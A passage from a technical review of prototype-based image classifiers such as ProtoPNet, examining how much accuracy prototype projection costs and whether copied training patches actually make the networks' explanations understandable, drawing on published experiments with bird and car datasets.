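| ProtoSolo, birds | ResNet-50 | After refit | 74.8% | 74.9% |
| ProtoSolo, cars | ResNet-50 | After refit | 89.1% | 89.5% |
| ProtoPNet and TesNet, birds | ResNet-34 | At each projection | Sharp drop, shown as a curve | – |
| MGProto, birds | ResNet-34 | At each projection | No drop, shown as a curve | – |

Peng and colleagues trained the unprojected networks for ten epochs, then adjusted only the last layer until the training loss leveled off. Their figures therefore measure the accuracy loss that remains after training, not the drop immediately after projection. They interpret the results as evidence that skipping projection improves accuracy.

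ProtoSolo's prototypes lie only about 0.01 from the nearest training feature maps, so projection hardly moves them. The versions with and without projection still differ by 0.4 points on cars, and some of that difference may come from training rather than projection. The same may be true of ProtoPNet's difference on birds, which isn't much larger at 0.6 points.

Projection also lowers accuracy much less here than ProtoSolo's central design choice does. When Peng and colleagues made ProtoPNet count only the best of its ten prototypes per species, its accuracy on birds was 72.4%, about 7 points below either figure for the usual design.

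### A baseline that may come from another paper

A more serious problem with the projected ProtoPNet figures is that the bird result, 79.2% with a spread of 0.1, is identical to the one Chen and colleagues published for ProtoPNet in 2019. Chen and colleagues used a ResNet-34 backbone and reported no ResNet-50 result for birds, whereas Peng and colleagues use ResNet-50.

Both projected figures, 79.2% and 86.1%, also appear in Peng and colleagues' overview of existing prototype models, which cites an earlier paper for the comparison. Peng and colleagues probably copied the figures from published results instead of training a projected ProtoPNet themselves, though a match to one decimal place could be a coincidence. If they did copy them, the ProtoPNet rows compare a projected network on one backbone with an unprojected network on another.

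The change of backbone could bias the comparison in either direction, because a larger ResNet doesn't always make ProtoPNet more accurate. Chen and colleagues' version scored 79.2% on birds with ResNet-34 but 78.0% with ResNet-152. A projected ResNet-50 version might score above or below 79.2%, so the true loss on birds could be larger than 0.6 points, or there could be no loss.

Other experiments by Peng and colleagues suggest that 3.8 points overstates the accuracy lost to projection on cars. They trained a ProtoPNet with one prototype per class, apparently with projection, and it reached 87.7% on cars and 72.6% on birds. The projected baseline, with ten prototypes per class, scored 6.6 points higher on birds but 1.6 points lower on cars. A weaker backbone in the baseline would explain this odd pattern.

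If a projected ResNet-50 network with ten prototypes is at least as accurate on cars as the one with a single prototype, it would reach at least 87.7%, and the remaining loss would be at most 2.2 points. This is only an estimate from a related model, but it shows how much the size of the loss depends on the baseline.

### The evidence for a drastic drop

Wang and colleagues' curves show accuracy falling whenever ProtoPNet or TesNet projects its prototypes. They cover only bird images and a ResNet-34 backbone, and the paper doesn't give the drops as percentages. The curves are good evidence that accuracy drops immediately in these networks, but they don't establish how large the drop is in other settings.

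Wang and colleagues also say that further rounds of training reduce the damage slightly, but that final accuracy remains well below its initial level. This conflicts with the small difference that Peng and colleagues report for birds. The doubtful baseline, the different backbones or the length of training could explain the conflict. The photographs may also matter, since Peng and colleagues cropped theirs to the bird, while Wang and colleagues' main results use full photographs.

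Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the large distances between prototypes and their nearest training patches, which they plot for five species. They made the plot with t-SNE, which arranges vectors of many numbers in two dimensions. t-SNE is designed to keep close neighbours together but doesn't preserve distances, so a wide gap in the plot doesn't necessarily mean a large distance in the network. The 1.36 that Peng and colleagues measured for ProtoPNet on birds is better evidence that its prototypes can lie far from real patches.

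ProtoTree has no refit or other training after projection, so its final accuracy includes the whole immediate drop. Peng and colleagues list it at 82.2% on birds and 86.6% on cars, both slightly above the projected ProtoPNet. These results show that a prototype model can perform well without training after projection, but they don't show how accurate ProtoTree was before it.

Two later models in the same list do better than ProtoPNet on both datasets. ProtoPool, which shares prototypes between classes, reaches 80.3% on birds and 88.9% on cars. ST-ProtoPNet, which trains some prototypes close to the boundary between classes and others far from it, reaches 83.6% and 88.7%. These, too, are accuracies of finished networks, so a high figure could mean that projection lowered accuracy only slightly or that the network was very accurate before projection.

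### ProtoPNet and ordinary networks

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary networks on photographs cropped to the bird. Each figure is the average of three training runs:

| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% | −3.5 |
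| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% | −2.1 |

On cars, the two designs differed by at most 3 points.

Projection could have lowered accuracy by more than 3.5 points, because other differences between the designs may have raised it. With VGG-19, projection could have lowered accuracy by 4 points if the rest of the design had added 6.9. With ResNet-152, projection might not have lowered accuracy at all, and the restriction to prototype scores could account for the whole deficit.

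The backbone largely determines whether ProtoPNet is more accurate than an ordinary network. Accuracy ranges from 74.6% to 82.3% for the ordinary networks and from 76.1% to 80.2% for the ProtoPNets. ProtoPNet is more accurate on the two backbones where the ordinary network is weakest, and less accurate on the other four.

Chen and colleagues also raised accuracy while keeping projection by adding the logits of three ProtoPNets, with VGG-19, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 backbones. The combination reached 84.8% on cropped birds, compared with 80.2% for the best of the three alone. On cars, a combination with the same three backbones reached 91.4%. The 4.6-point gain on birds would make up for most of the losses discussed here, but the explanation draws on three times as many prototypes.

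### Cosine similarity

A study published in 2026 at WACV, a computer vision conference, found much larger differences between projected networks (detailed results are in *Appendix for Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*). The researchers trained some ProtoPNets that score patches by distance, as the original does, and others that use cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors.

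An automated search chose the settings for each version. After every training run, it used the results so far to predict which settings were worth trying next. The researchers set aside 10% of the training photographs as a validation set for comparing the runs. They also tested a mixed version that scales all vectors to the same length and then uses the original distance formula. For the models with the best validation results, accuracy on birds was:

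| Backbone | Distance | Distance after scaling | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 69.2% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.5% | 85.8% | 86.5% |
| VGG-19 | 69.2% | 67.3% | 73.4% |

On cars, cosine led by 2.3 to 12.4 points in a related set of experiments. (The researchers used a re-uploaded copy of the dataset with some wrong labels because the original was no longer available.)

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of projection, because prototypes were projected in every network in the table and the appendix gives no accuracy from before that step. Cosine similarity could have reduced the accuracy lost in projection, or it could have improved the network by the same amount before projection.

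The researchers found that the distance-based networks concentrated much of the useful information in a few directions of the latent space, so many of the numbers in each vector added little. The cosine networks spread the information more evenly and performed better when they used all of it. This suggests a general improvement that would help a network whether or not it projected its prototypes.

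The largest gain also depends on a weak baseline. Chen and colleagues had reached 75.7% on full bird photographs with DenseNet-161 and 72.7% with VGG-19, using the original distance formula. Against those figures, cosine's lead shrinks from 9.4 points to 2.9 with DenseNet-161 and from 4.2 to 0.7 with VGG-19. The researchers who tested cosine describe their experiments as a test of how easy each model is to tune, not of the best accuracy it can reach. Their training epochs were also a tenth as long as ProtoPNet's, and they suspect the longer schedule helped the distance-based version.

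ResNet-50 scored far higher than the other backbones in both versions, but unlike them, it had been pretrained on iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs. With the distance formula, it was 15.3 points more accurate than DenseNet-161. An unnoticed change of backbone or pretraining can therefore easily outweigh the 0.6 points at issue in Peng and colleagues' bird comparison.

### What makes the loss larger or smaller

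Projection distance should affect accuracy, since a prototype that doesn't move can't change a prediction. ProtoSolo's results fit this expectation, with tiny distances and small differences in accuracy. ProtoPNet's results fit less well. Its prototypes lie 1.36 from their nearest patches on birds and 1.16 on cars, but the reported accuracy loss is 0.6 points on birds and 3.8 points on cars. The doubtful baseline may explain the reversal.

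Moving prototypes the same distance can also reduce accuracy more in one network than in another, because a move matters most when the prototype was close to the test patch. Theorem 2.1 therefore limits each move relative to the distance between the prototype and the image.

The appendix adds some indirect evidence. At the first projection, the researchers compared how close prototypes were to images of their own class and to images of other classes. Cosine networks separated the two better than the original distance-based networks, and better separation predicted higher accuracy at the end of training. A prototype surrounded by patches of its own class may have a suitable replacement nearby, so projection would move it less. But good separation also makes classification easier in general, so the result doesn't show that shorter moves caused the higher accuracy.

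**The similarity measure** determines how much moving a prototype changes the score. Suppose a test patch and a prototype are identical vectors of length 1, and projection moves the prototype by 0.1 to another vector of length 1. ProtoPNet's formula lowers the score from 9.21 to 4.61, while cosine similarity falls only from 1 to 0.995.

The change in cosine similarity can never exceed the projection distance if all vectors have length 1. For a patch z and a prototype that moves from b to a, the change is

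|z · a − z · b| = |z · (a − b)| ≤ ‖a − b‖

Scores for different classes are also closer together under cosine similarity, so a small change can still reverse a decision. Large weights in the last layer would magnify that change.

The version with scaled vectors helps test whether the steep formula is the main problem. It keeps ProtoPNet's sharp peak, but its squared distances equal 2 − 2 × cosine similarity, so it ranks patches exactly as cosine does. If the peak caused a large, lasting loss of accuracy, this version should do much worse than cosine after projection. It trailed by only 0.8 points with DenseNet-161 and 0.7 with ResNet-50, though by 6.1 with VGG-19. For the first two backbones, most of the improvement seems to come from giving all vectors the same length. The refit and later training may also recover much of the accuracy that a steep formula loses at first.

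**The number of prototypes** can increase or reduce the accuracy lost to projection. If projection shifts ten similarity scores up or down independently, some of the shifts cancel out. Their sum is typically about three times as large as a single shift, while ten equally useful prototypes provide ten times as much evidence as one. Projection is then less likely to change a decision based on all ten than a decision based on one.

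Projection also reduces the number of prototypes when it merges some of them. The appendix reports what share of the original prototypes remained distinct in the most accurate 10% of models. On birds with DenseNet-161, the results were:

| Model | Distance: prototypes left | Cosine: prototypes left |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 64.8% | 28.9% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 18.5% | 54.7% |

A ProtoPNet that starts with 2,000 prototypes would keep about 1,300 distinct ones with the distance formula and 580 with cosine. Cosine was more accurate for both models, although it left fewer distinct prototypes in one and more in the other, so merging doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. If several prototypes responded to nearly the same feature, merging them removes little information.

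**Further training** lets the network adapt to the projected prototypes, but each round of joint training requires another projection, which can cause another drop in accuracy. Wang and colleagues saw only a slight benefit from repeating the cycle. The first drop is a poor estimate of the final loss of accuracy because the network changes so much between the first and last projections.

### Test photographs used during training

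All these comparisons assume that the test photographs played no part in training. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues found in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) that ProtoPNet's original code used test accuracy during training. The resulting accuracy can be too high, because selecting the version that scores best on the test photographs favors versions that did well partly by luck.

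The cosine experiments indicate how large this effect can be. For birds, the appendix lists both the model with the best validation result and the model with the best test result for 30 combinations of model, similarity measure and backbone. Choosing by test accuracy rather than validation accuracy raised the reported figure by 0.5 points on average and by up to 2.5, though it made no difference in 14 of the 30 cases.

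This measures the effect of choosing between finished models, which may differ from the effect in ProtoPNet's code. Still, the average of 0.5 points is almost as large as the reported difference between projected and unprojected ProtoPNets on birds. Peng and colleagues adopted ProtoPNet's training configuration, and if they also used the test photographs this way, their figures could have the same problem.

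Choosing models by test accuracy can make projection look more or less harmful than it is. If a researcher picks the epoch with the highest test accuracy before projection, that accuracy is partly luck, and even a harmless change to the network will tend to lower it. If the researcher instead tries several projected versions and reports the best, luck can hide a real loss. The comparison with ordinary networks is also unfair if the researcher used test accuracy to guide training only for the prototype model.

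## Whether a real training patch makes a prototype understandable

Projection makes a prototype's vector equal to that of a training patch, but people reading an explanation see only two image patches and a score. They assume the score is high because the patches look alike. That assumption can be wrong, as Donnelly and colleagues noticed when their network matched patches that showed different things.

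In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested the assumption that two patches look similar to ProtoPNet if and only if they look similar to a person. They found exceptions in both directions in networks trained on bird photographs.

### Matches that people wouldn't make

In their first test, Hoffmann and colleagues started with correctly classified photographs in which a prototype matched a sensible place, such as a head prototype matching the bird's head. They then changed the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the same prototype match the bird's stomach. The networks still named the right species, but the explanation now paired a picture of a head with a stomach. Of 200 sampled photographs, this worked for at least one of the five strongest matches in 99.5% with a ResNet-18 backbone and 93% with ResNet-34.

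These changes were designed to mislead the network. They show that a high score doesn't guarantee a visible resemblance, but they don't measure how often explanations of ordinary photographs are wrong.

The second test is closer to something that could happen by accident. JPEG compression makes image files smaller by discarding detail, and it leaves faint marks that people rarely notice. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random, heavily compressed their training photographs, and left the other 100 species alone. A real dataset could end up like this if its photographs came from different sources. They trained three networks on the mixture and tested each one twice:

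| Backbone | Test photographs compressed as in training | Original test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The photographs of the untouched species are the same in both tests, so the other 100 species account for the whole loss. If the networks were equally accurate on both halves at first, their accuracy on the compressed species fell from about 80% to between 9% and 18% once the marks were gone. The networks had evidently learned to recognise these species partly by their compression marks.

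When Hoffmann and colleagues replaced a compressed test photograph with its original, the score of the best-matching prototype dropped sharply, although the two versions look almost the same. Other prototypes often became the strongest matches, so the scores hadn't all fallen by the same amount. The networks' explanations showed an ordinary piece of a bird next to a similar piece of the test photograph, with no sign that compression affected the score.

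An ordinary network might well lose accuracy in this test too, since neural networks are known to handle compression poorly, but a prototype network is supposed to reveal what it relies on. Here a projected prototype can exactly match a patch from a compressed photograph, including the compression marks, and still mislead anyone who looks at the picture. An unprojected prototype could learn the same marks. These tests used only networks with projected prototypes, so they can't show whether projection makes the problem better or worse.

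### Colour, shape or texture

Even when two patches look alike, a single picture doesn't show which property produced the score, as in the earlier example of the red wing. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, proposed adding this information to the picture. They alter a photograph's hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture, one at a time, and measure how far the prototype's score falls. Suppose a score of 4.0 drops to 1.5 when they shift the hue, but only to 3.8 when they warp the shape. Hue then has an importance of 2.5 and shape 0.2.

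To describe a prototype in general, they averaged these differences over all training photographs, giving more weight to those that matched it well. Without the weights, the many photographs that don't contain the feature would pull every property's importance towards zero. They also adjusted the five alterations so that each changed the backbone's output by the same average amount. Otherwise a property could seem important only because they had altered it more.

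A reader would probably misunderstand two of the prototypes, even though both are exact copies of training patches. One appears to show webbed feet but responds mainly to the colour red. The other appears to show a red eye but responds to the light and dark stripes around the eye, so it also matches birds with black eyes.

The evidence for the method is mainly examples like these. Nauta and colleagues did not test whether the added information helps readers. They compared importance scores from training and test photographs and cite tiny p-values as proof that the two sets agree. But a tiny p-value in that kind of test normally means the two sets differ.

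The method needs only similarity scores, so it would work without projection. It could be especially useful for unprojected prototypes, because it describes the learned vector itself, even when the nearest training patch is far away.

### The part of the photograph behind a patch

The box around a prototype leaves out some of the pixels that can affect its latent patch. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) show in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that the full area, called the receptive field, is on average the entire image in most of the backbones that researchers had used for these models. The smallest, in VGG-19, covers about 70% of the image. A prototype whose box shows a bird's head may therefore also depend on the branch under its feet.

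The box can also be in the wrong place if the backbone doesn't preserve positions, as mentioned for PIP-Net. Carmichael and colleagues give the example of a backbone that swaps the rows and columns of its grid. ProtoPNet would make the same predictions, but the heat map would highlight the wrong places.

A receptive field shows which pixels can affect a patch, but some of them may hardly matter. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, measured the pixels' effect by blacking them out. In a ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, blacking out the most important 2% of pixels removed more than 80% of a prototype's score on average, while with VGG-19 it took about 7%. So the score can depend heavily on a small area even if the receptive field is large, although the remaining pixels may still contribute.

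The usual drawing method often misses that area. Xu-Darme and colleagues compared it with prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), which traces a score back through the network's layers to individual pixels. For ProtoTree, the decision-tree model, they blacked out up to 2% of the pixels that each method marked as most important. The usual method did hardly better than chance. The prototypes kept 98% of their score on average, compared with 99% for randomly chosen pixels and 78% for PRP.

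They then counted how many pictures seemed to show only background, meaning that less than 5% of the picture lay on the bird:

| Network | Prototypes, usual method | Prototypes, PRP | Matched test patches, usual method | Matched test patches, PRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | 35.4% | 0.5% | 51.9% | 0.5% |
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19 | 15.4% | 10.0% | 23.3% | 16.6% |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | 2.1% | 1.4% | 8.8% | 8.0% |

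Almost all of ProtoTree's prototypes respond to the bird, but its usual pictures make a third of them look as if they had learned the background. The gap is smaller for ProtoPNet, probably because Xu-Darme and colleagues cropped its photographs to the bird. Overlap with the bird can't prove that a picture is faithful, and the similar measure for ProtoSolo has the same limitation, but the blackout test independently favours PRP.

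ProtoPNet and ProtoTree both project their prototypes, so their explanations start from the right photograph and the right vector. They can still highlight the wrong place. Xu-Darme and colleagues did not test unprojected prototypes, but the same highlighting method would cause the same errors for those too.

### Recognising birds with car prototypes

If a network needed meaningful prototypes to classify birds, high accuracy would be some evidence that its prototypes were meaningful. *Birds look like cars* tests this by giving a bird classifier prototypes from unrelated photographs. Its authors, Hubert Baniecki and Przemyslaw Biecek, trained ProtoViT on birds and then replaced each prototype with the closest match from a collection of car photographs. They also tried 2,044 photographs of bird species that the classifier didn't have to recognise. After the replacement they fine-tuned the classifier.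 Its accuracy on bird photographs was:

| Backbone | Prototypes from the right birds | From other bird species | From cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

With the best backbone, car prototypes lowered accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. Some matches share a colour, such as blue birds with blue cars. Others are stranger, like the bird's eye that matched a headlight with a score of 3.23 out of a possible 4.

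One likely reason is that prototypes can work as landmarks. A person's distances from enough landmarks determine their location, whatever the landmarks are. Similarly, a bird patch's similarities to hundreds of car patches can contain much of the information needed to identify the species, and the last layer can learn to use it. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the prototypes represent features of birds.

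Defenders of projection can object that the experiment breaks ProtoPNet's rule, which allows only patches from the prototype's own species. They can also object that anyone who opened the source photographs would see cars at once. That objection is weaker for the unfamiliar birds, because few readers would notice from a small patch that a wing belongs to the wrong species.

Leaving prototypes unprojected doesn't solve this problem. PIP-Net has no projection step, so this particular replacement can't be made there. But if pictures only illustrate a learned vector, the network never uses them, and someone could swap them for pictures of cars without changing the accuracy. With projection, the swap at least changed the calculation and reduced accuracy by 1.5 to 6.7 points.

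### How many prototypes settle a decision

ProtoPNet's explanations usually show only the strongest matches, often ten out of 2,000. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) tested whether those matches are enough to determine the prediction. An explanation passes their test if every image that fits it would get the same label.

They illustrate the problem with an invented network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins:

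| Prototype | Score | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The totals are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network predicts a royal penguin. An explanation with one prototype would show the royal beak and its score of 8. But another image could have the same royal beak score and also score 6 for the emperor beak and 7 for the neck patch. Its emperor total would be 137, and the network would predict an emperor penguin. The explanation "it has a royal beak" fits both images, even though the network classifies them differently.

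Adding the second-highest score solves the problem here. If the neck patch scores 3 and comes second, none of the other three prototypes can score above 3. In the worst case for the royal penguin, the emperor beak and the belly score 3 and the crest scores 0. The totals are then 81 for emperor and 95 for royal, so the prediction can't change.

Soria and colleagues' simplest algorithm adds scores from the highest down until the predicted class wins even in the worst case. For a ProtoPNet trained on birds, it needed 239 prototypes on average, with 217 for correct predictions and 352 for wrong ones. For cars, it needed 25 on average and 12 for correct predictions.

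Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of the usual explanations from their networks are misleading. That may be too harsh, because the worst case can combine scores that no real photograph would produce. A shorter list of comparisons might be enough to determine the prediction for every image the network is likely to see. Still, nobody could reasonably inspect 239 comparisons to check one prediction.

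In a later paper, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, extended the test to other designs. Using the same algorithm, they found these averages for birds and for a collection of 37 cat and dog breeds:

| Network | Prototypes needed, birds | Prototypes needed, pets |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 314 | 99 |
| Gaussian version of ProtoPNet | 95 | 63 |
| TesNet | 58 | about 16 |
| PIP-Net | 18 | 131 |

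(The pets figure for TesNet comes from the reported share of its prototypes, 4.4%.) PIP-Net, which has no projection, needed the fewest prototypes for birds but the most for pets. TesNet, which projects its prototypes, did well on both. These networks differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of projection, but it gives no reason to think projection makes explanations longer or shorter. The test depends only on scores and weights, so one could also apply it to unprojected prototypes.

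### What people make of the explanations

In *HIVE* (2021), Kim and colleagues tested how explanations affect the judgement of nearly 1,000 participants. They compared ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with GradCAM, which highlights influential regions of an image, and BagNet, which classifies an image from small pieces. The results suggest that explanations led people to trust even incorrect predictions, and weren't distinct enough to help them tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. Participants in the ProtoTEx study also followed wrong predictions about propaganda.

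Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticise the design of these experiments. Participants had to give detailed ratings, which are unreliable when people understand the options differently. They also saw the prototypes sorted by class and without their scores, although the networks use these scores to classify images. And the experiments kept ProtoPNet's rectangles, which can include parts of the bird when the heat map points to the background.

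Davoodi and colleagues instead wanted to test three things separately: whether people understand the prototype, whether it looks like the matching part of the new image, and whether the decision as a whole makes sense. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who had to pass a qualification test. In the first experiment, workers saw pairs of prototypes from different methods and chose the better one. Each worker judged ten pairs, including two to check for careless answers. Davoodi and colleagues outlined the strongest part of the heat map instead of using the rectangle.

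Davoodi and colleagues compared six prototype networks with ACE, a method that cuts training images into pieces and groups similar ones. They used images of birds, cars, and seven groups of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. ACE also shows real pieces of training images, so using real images can't explain a preference between ACE and a projected network. The networks did differ in accuracy, though. ProtoPool reached only 49.5% on cars, while they trained the other networks to at least 70%.

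Neither study compared a projected network with an unprojected copy. Davoodi and colleagues' first experiment, like the ProtoSSL ratings, couldn't have told the two apart anyway, because the pictures would have been the same for both.

### Repairs that keep projection

A defender of projection can reply that copying a training patch causes none of these problems. The backbone determines what counts as similar, the drawing method determines where the box goes, and the last layer determines how many prototypes matter. Researchers can improve all three and still project. This is a good defence, but most of these improvements would also help networks with unprojected prototypes.

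Hoffmann and colleagues tried two fixes. For the head-and-stomach problem, they trained networks on deliberately altered images. The success rate of their alterations then fell from 99.5% to 34% of photographs with ResNet-18, and from 93% to 27% with ResNet-34. But accuracy on normal photographs also fell by about 20 points, from 75.8% to 56.3% with ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with ResNet-34.

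The compression problem was easier to reduce. The researchers compressed each training photograph with a probability of 50%, whatever its species, so compression marks no longer helped to identify the bird. Accuracy was then 76% to 78% on original photographs and about 75% to 77% on the partly compressed test set. The prototype scores also became more stable, though some unexplained changes remained. This repair works only if someone already suspects compression, and a hospital whose scanners leave different marks would have to discover those marks before it could correct for them.

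Carmichael and colleagues tried to repair the location problem in their own model, PixPNet. They consider projection arguably the most important stage of training and keep it, but they calculate exactly which pixels can affect each latent patch and draw the picture from those. They also take patches from earlier layers of some backbones, where receptive fields are smaller. On full bird photographs, the results were:

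| Backbone | Average receptive field, as a share of the image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 9.7% | 75.3% |
| VGG-16 | 52.5% | 79.8% |
| VGG-19 | 70.4% | 80.1% |
| ResNeXt | 100% | 81.8% |

The test of the new pictures started with random pixels and restored the photograph's pixels in the heat map's order of importance. With the VGG-13 version, the prototype regained its original score after 13% of the pixels were restored, compared with 84% for ProtoPNet's enlarged heat map on the same network.

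Carmichael and colleagues claim that PixPNet is the only model of its kind that truly finds parts of objects. The VGG-13 version best supports this claim, since each patch depends on about a tenth of the image. In the most accurate version, a patch can depend on every pixel. Judging by the figures, locating patches precisely seems to lower accuracy by several points, though the backbones also differ in other ways.

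PixPNet also simplifies the last layer by making a species' total the sum of its own ten similarity scores. A reader can check that total with ten numbers instead of 4,000 scores and weights, but would still need the scores of the other 199 species to confirm that none has a higher total.
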